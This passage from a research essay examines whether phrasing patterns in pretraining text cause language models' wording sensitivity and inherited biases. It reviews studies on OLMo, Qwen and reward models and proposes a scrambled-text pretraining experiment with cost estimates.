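It is less certain how far the result extends to wording sensitivity. Many of the treatment prompts add a suggestion, as the anchoring question does, or change a fact, such as which group a person belongs to. None of the 32 biases concerns typos, formatting or ordinary synonyms. The framing effect comes closest, but the fully tuned models do not show the difference between backbones on that bias.

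### Does more post-training make the backbone matter less?

If post-training gradually overrides the backbone, the backbone's influence will depend on how much post-training a model receives. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Their LoRA models achieved at least 85% of the original improvement on MMLU, but exam scores may recover before other behaviour does. When Ivison and colleagues tried QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the frozen weights, it fell furthest behind full fine-tuning on long, open-ended answers. Lighter tuning could therefore exaggerate the backbone's influence. The Llama 2 and Mistral models reduce this worry because they were fully fine-tuned.

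*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the amount of training. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers use its scores to train assistants. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The pretrained models differed in the same way.

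The gap was widest at the start of training and then narrowed. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, before it had closed. Across runs of different sizes, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, and reward models made from Qwen still differed from both after that much training. A study with 13,000 pairs would therefore have found a much larger role for the backbone than one with 106,000, even with the same backbones.

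The kind of post-training matters as well as the amount. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a preference for harmless options through the training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. With plain-text prompts, the preference stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning and then jumped during preference optimisation. It never appeared in a related reasoning model, which was trained on preferences between reasoning traces instead of chat responses. An experiment that stops after instruction tuning, as the cross-tuning study did, would miss such an effect.

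In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on each of two sets of preference data with each of two training methods, making eight combinations. They had the models choose what to say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Qwen still put more weight on being informative than Llama did with either dataset, but the four models trained with one of the methods reached a similar balance between trying to appear informative and trying to appear kind.

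Both starting points in that experiment were instruction-tuned models, as were the models Christian and colleagues used to train their reward models. The differences that survived could therefore come partly from the developers' instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the pretrained versions of their models. Murthy and colleagues did not test pretrained versions, so their result shows that later training does not erase earlier training, but not which part of the earlier training caused the differences.

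## What would show that human phrasing patterns are the cause?

Cross-tuning suggests that something fixed before instruction tuning affects a model's biases. To test whether human phrasing is responsible, researchers need to know what the pretraining text contains and be able to change it. This is difficult partly because people no longer write all of the text.

### Base models are not clean samples of human text

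OLMo 3 is a good model for examining this because its developers released the text used at every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. The developers kept question-and-answer sets and chat data out of this stage. But the web pages run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots presumably wrote some of them. Šekrst's counts of assistant phrases in Dolma, a similar collection, suggest the same.

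The developers also used chatbot text to select web pages. They trained a classifier to recognise good pages, using positive examples that included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times and left out low-scoring ones. Such a filter could change what kind of text tends to follow a given phrasing, even if people wrote every page. For example, if it removes poor answers to casually worded questions and keeps good ones, a model trained on the remaining pages would be less likely to predict a poor answer after casual wording.

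After the first stage comes midtraining, a short final part of pretraining on more carefully selected text. OLMo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens:

| Kind of text | Share of tokens | Labelled synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4% | No |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | Yes |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Yes |
| Code from GitHub | 10.0% | No |
| Rewritten Python code | 10.0% | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | Yes |
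| Instructions with responses | 6.1% | Yes |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% | No |

The synthetic kinds add up to nearly 58%. The label is broad and includes Flan, which consists of templates filled in from existing benchmarks, but language models wrote or rewrote much of the rest. For one dataset, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. Information from a forum then appears in the wording of an exam, which weakens the kind of link between content and phrasing that the source-mixture account relies on.

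Midtraining is less than 2% of the total, but it may have more influence than its size suggests. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

The instruction data in OLMo 3's midtraining comes from Flan and Tülu 3, so a repeat of the cross-tuning experiment with OLMo 3 would start from a base model already trained on Flan, one of the two datasets being compared. OLMo 2 has the same problem. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised mix added late in pretraining, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17.0 billion tokens of Flan in that mix.

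Other developers use far more model-written text. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), earlier Qwen models generated trillions of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's pretraining text, in the form of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Patterns in that text might explain why Qwen3-Base's results vary so much between ways of asking for a capital. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for pretraining, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

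Pythia was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, before model-written text was common online. Its sensitivity to wording is therefore much easier to attribute to human text than Qwen3-Base's is. But Pythia is a weak model by current standards.

OLMo 3's developers trained one model on a midtraining mix that included instructions and reasoning traces, and another on a mix of the same size without them. The first model's average benchmark score was 50.7, and the second's was 48.8. Testing both models on several wordings of each question would show whether assistant-style text in pretraining changes wording sensitivity.

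### Counting phrasings and their continuations

Open training text allows researchers to predict the effect of a wording before they test it. Let $n(w,a)$ be the number of times that wording $w$ precedes answer $a$ in the text. For two wordings and two possible answers, the text predicts a shift of

$$\Delta_{\text{text}} = \log \frac{n(w_1,a)}{n(w_1,b)} - \log \frac{n(w_2,a)}{n(w_2,b)}.$$

Suppose that answer $a$ follows the first wording 90 times and answer $b$ follows it 10 times, while the counts for the second wording are 60 and 40. If a base model has learned this link between wording and answer, the log odds it gives to $a$ over $b$ should be $\log 9 - \log 1.5 \approx 1.79$ higher under the first wording. Multiplying both counts for one wording by a thousand leaves the prediction unchanged, so the test separates the link from the wording's frequency. *Adam's Law* and the perplexity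 studies measured only how common or predictable the wording was.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, similarly separated two possible causes of a grammatical preference. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but rarely "donated the library the books", although "gave the library the books" is fine. One theory is that people avoid the odd form because they keep hearing the usual one in its place. Another is that hearing the verb often in any other construction is enough to make them avoid it.

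Guo and colleagues counted such constructions in the Pile and Dolma with parsing software, then measured how much less probability 14 base models gave the unusual form than the usual one. In OLMo 7B, the difference was 2.37 bits per word, a factor of about 5, for verbs like "donate" that appear mostly in one form, compared with 0.32 bits for verbs that allow both. Across verbs, the difference had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of uses in the usual form, after controlling for the verb's overall frequency. Its correlation with overall frequency was only 0.24 after controlling for that share.

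These results suggest that base models learn which of two competing phrasings people use with a particular verb, and not only how familiar each verb is. But the study measured $P(w)$, the probability of a wording, while wording sensitivity concerns $P(a \mid w)$, the probability of an answer given that wording. A model may assign a very low probability to "donated the library the books" and still correctly answer a question that contains it.

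Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, measured continuations instead. They tested whether models complete "Airplanes are" with "fast", and did the same for 198 other pairs of a category and a feature. For the Pythia models they examined how the Pile expresses each pair, and for two OLMo 3 models they used Dolma 3, its pretraining text. One of their measures was pointwise mutual information, which shows how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

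$$\mathrm{PMI}(c,f) = \log \frac{P(c,f)}{P(c)\,P(f)}.$$

Only the larger models learned better when the PMI between category and feature was higher. Models of every size used a fact less flexibly when more of the text stated it as a plain rule, such as "Airplanes are fast".

The study's closest test of wording added an irrelevant word to a statement, as in "Red airplanes are". In two of the larger Pythia models, the completion (here "fast") was at least about as probable without the added word as with it for 95.5% of the pairs, compared with 71.4% in the smallest model. A pair passes this test even if the added word makes the completion much less probable, so the result doesn't show that larger models are less sensitive to wording. The result would also fit the suggestion by Mun and colleagues that larger models memorise the plain statement more strongly.

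Counting how often a phrasing appears in the training text has several limits. Exact matches are rare, as Gonen and colleagues found with OPT's training text. Researchers can use a language model to find looser matches, but the classifier Mun and colleagues used agreed with human judgements only 83% of the time. The counts also have to come from the text as the model saw it, including repeated pages. Even those counts don't show how much more the text seen late in training may have affected the model than the text seen early.

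Counting how often a text appears in training data can lead to wrong predictions. OLMo 3's developers found that their uncleaned midtraining data contained all of GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark used in *Adam's Law*, yet a model trained on it did worse on GSM8K than one trained on the cleaned data. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and attributed it to a mismatch between the format of the leaked problems and that of the test. If they are right, a count of the problems would have predicted the wrong result because it ignored their format.

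Even a very accurate prediction would only be a correlation, so researchers also need to change the text.

### What happens when researchers change the training text

Guo and colleagues went on to change how often a model saw each construction. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences per condition and repeated each condition with five random seeds. The table shows how the preference for the usual form changed, in bits per word:

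| Change to the fine-tuning sentences | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control verbs, with balanced sentences | +0.03 |

The effects went in the expected directions, so the frequency of a phrasing in training text can cause a model to prefer it. In the third row, tripling the unusual form had less effect than making the two forms equally frequent, which makes sense only if the unusual form was still rarer after tripling. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning a finished model is weaker evidence than controlling its training text from the start. The experiment also measured which phrasings the model preferred, not whether phrasing changed its answers.

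In an older experiment, described in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining OLMo from saved checkpoints and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training data. They inserted some passages ten times in identical words, some ten times in different paraphrases, and some only once. They then measured the probability the model gave to a missing phrase in a sentence from the original passage and in a paraphrase of it.

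After identical repeats, the probability of the missing phrase rose more in the original sentence than in the paraphrase. After paraphrased repeats, this gap almost disappeared. Because the network and tokenisation were the same in both conditions, this is direct evidence that the pretraining text can affect how much a model's output depends on wording.

This result is not evidence about human phrasing patterns, however. GPT-4 wrote the passages, and no phrasing was linked to a different answer because every version of a passage led to the same facts. Part of the result is also unsurprising, because with paraphrased repeats the model no longer saw the original sentence every time, so that sentence had less of an advantage.

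Mun and colleagues trained a model from scratch so that no earlier text could influence it. They inserted two invented facts, that "valins" are poor and "pezzdens" are fast, into a collection of simple stories, and varied how the stories expressed them. Some versions only repeated the fact. Others gave examples, exceptions or circumstances that made it more or less true, and some mixed all of these. Repetition alone made the model less able to adjust to context, while a mixture made learning more robust.

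Only this experiment controlled all of pretraining, but its model had just 68 million weights and it used only two facts. The tests mostly changed the circumstances described in the prompt, and a good model should respond to those changes. The stories come from TinyStories, which OpenAI models wrote, so human phrasing is again missing.

In a small test during OLMo 3's development, the developers varied the format of training text while keeping its content the same. They trained on Tülu 3 conversations late in pretraining, with and without a chat template's special tokens. With the special tokens, the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0 because the model included the tokens in its answers, and the scoring could no longer parse those answers. With a template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. A small amount of text late in pretraining can therefore change how a base model formats its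 answers, although most of the drop in score came from this parsing failure rather than worse arithmetic.

Two other projects varied the wording of prompts during post-training. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a training mix for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano in which 75% of the prompts had varied instructions, and reports that variation across wordings roughly halved. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained four models on several paraphrases of each instruction. For 57% of the weights, at least two paraphrases would have changed the weight in opposite directions. In fully fine-tuned models, resolving these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation in results on individual examples.

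Such training could reduce sensitivity whether it came from human phrasing, rare words or something else, so its success does not identify the cause.

### A two-by-two experiment

A decisive experiment would pretrain the same network on two versions of a text collection, one that keeps the links between phrasings and continuations and one that scrambles them. Researchers would test both base models for wording sensitivity, then give them the same post-training and test them again.

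To scramble the links between wordings and answers, researchers could choose pairs of interchangeable wordings, find every place in the pretraining text where either occurs, and shuffle the wordings among those places. Every wording and every answer would occur as often as before, but the joint distribution $P(w,a)$ would become $P(w)\,P(a)$, so the pointwise mutual information between wording $w$ and answer $a$ would be zero.

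In the earlier invented example, exam-style wording preceded the right answer 84% of the time and casual wording 66%. If half the text comes from each source, both wordings would precede the right answer 75% of the time after shuffling. Rare wordings would still be rare and odd spellings would still break into odd tokens, so any sensitivity that comes from rarity or tokenisation should remain.

The shuffling itself could do harm, for instance by putting "anyone know" into an exam paper. To control for this, the researchers could also shuffle wordings in the intact version, but only between texts of the same kind. Both versions would then contain similar numbers of edits, but in the intact version exam-style wording would still occur mostly in exams.

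Rewriting the whole collection with a language model would be easier, and developers already do this on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares recipes for synthetic pretraining text on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on such text would help test whether rewriting affects wording sensitivity. But the rewriting model adds its own phrasing patterns, so a change in sensitivity would not show that the human patterns were the cause.

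The outcome to measure is the signed gap, meaning accuracy under the first wording minus accuracy under the second. An ordinary spread would hide a reversal in which the other wording became better. These are invented results, in percentage points:

| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Links intact | 18 | 9 |
| Links scrambled | 4 | 5 |

Here the links account for 14 of the 18 points in the base model and 4 of the 9 points in the assistant. Comparing the two intact models alone would show only that post-training had halved the gap.

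Real results could follow several patterns:

| Base models | After the same post-training | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambling shrinks the gap | The difference remains | Human phrasing patterns cause part of the sensitivity, and some of it survives |
| Scrambling shrinks the gap | The difference disappears | The patterns affect base models, but post-training overrides them |
| Scrambling has no effect | No difference | These patterns are not the cause, or the model was too weak to learn them |
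| Scrambling has no effect | A difference appears | The first test missed a latent difference, or the two models learned differently from the same examples |

The test would be stronger with a third version of the text, in which the researchers reverse the links rather than scramble them, so that the casual wording occurs mainly in reliable sources. If human phrasing patterns are the cause, a model trained on this version should do better with the casual wording. Neither rarity nor tokenisation predicts this reversal.

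### Cost and scale

The experiment is affordable with a modest amount of training text. Ettinger and colleagues report that their seven-billion-weight model trains at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, and they price a GPU at $2 an hour. At that rate, pretraining such a model on 100 billion tokens would take about 3,600 GPU-hours and cost about $7,200. Using three random seeds for each of two versions of the text would take six runs and cost about $43,000. With the full 5.9 trillion tokens, the six runs would cost about $2.6 million. These estimates exclude editing the text, post-training and failed runs.

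Academic groups already train models at the smaller scale to study other questions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 500 million to seven billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. But they ran most configurations only once, and because of limited computing resources, they trained their largest models on only one text mixture.

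Repeated runs matter because two models trained on the same text may still prefer different wordings. Suppose the gap between two wordings varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three seeds for each version, the difference between versions has a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 2.4$$

points. An effect of 14 points would be obvious, but one of 4 points could easily be noise. Testing many pairs of wordings would help, as long as the researchers analysed each question separately. In Sadrieh's experiments, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from particular combinations of wording and example, so a wording that helps with one question may harm another.

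A different problem is that small models often answer multiple-choice, mathematics and coding questions no better than chance. For its small test models, the OLMo team therefore measures the probability of the correct answer, which can change long before accuracy does. The same measure would reveal effects of wording in a model too weak to answer correctly. But a much larger model might react differently, since the two Flan-T5 models reacted in opposite ways to "excludes" and "lacks".

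Choosing what to scramble may be the hardest part. Phrasing includes word choice, sentence structure, punctuation and tone, and no list of interchangeable wordings would cover them all. A result for a few hundred pairs of wordings would apply to those pairs and perhaps to similar ones.

An experiment needing less compute could use Chang and colleagues' injection method to add links between phrasing and answer to the pretraining data. Researchers would resume pretraining from an open checkpoint and insert texts about invented subjects, with exam-style texts giving one answer and casual texts another. They would swap the answers for half the subjects so that neither style had an advantage. They would then ask about each subject in both styles, before and after post-training. This would show whether a model can learn such links during pretraining and whether they survive post-training. How much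 of a model's ordinary wording sensitivity comes from such links would remain unknown, because links in real text are weaker and compete with many others.
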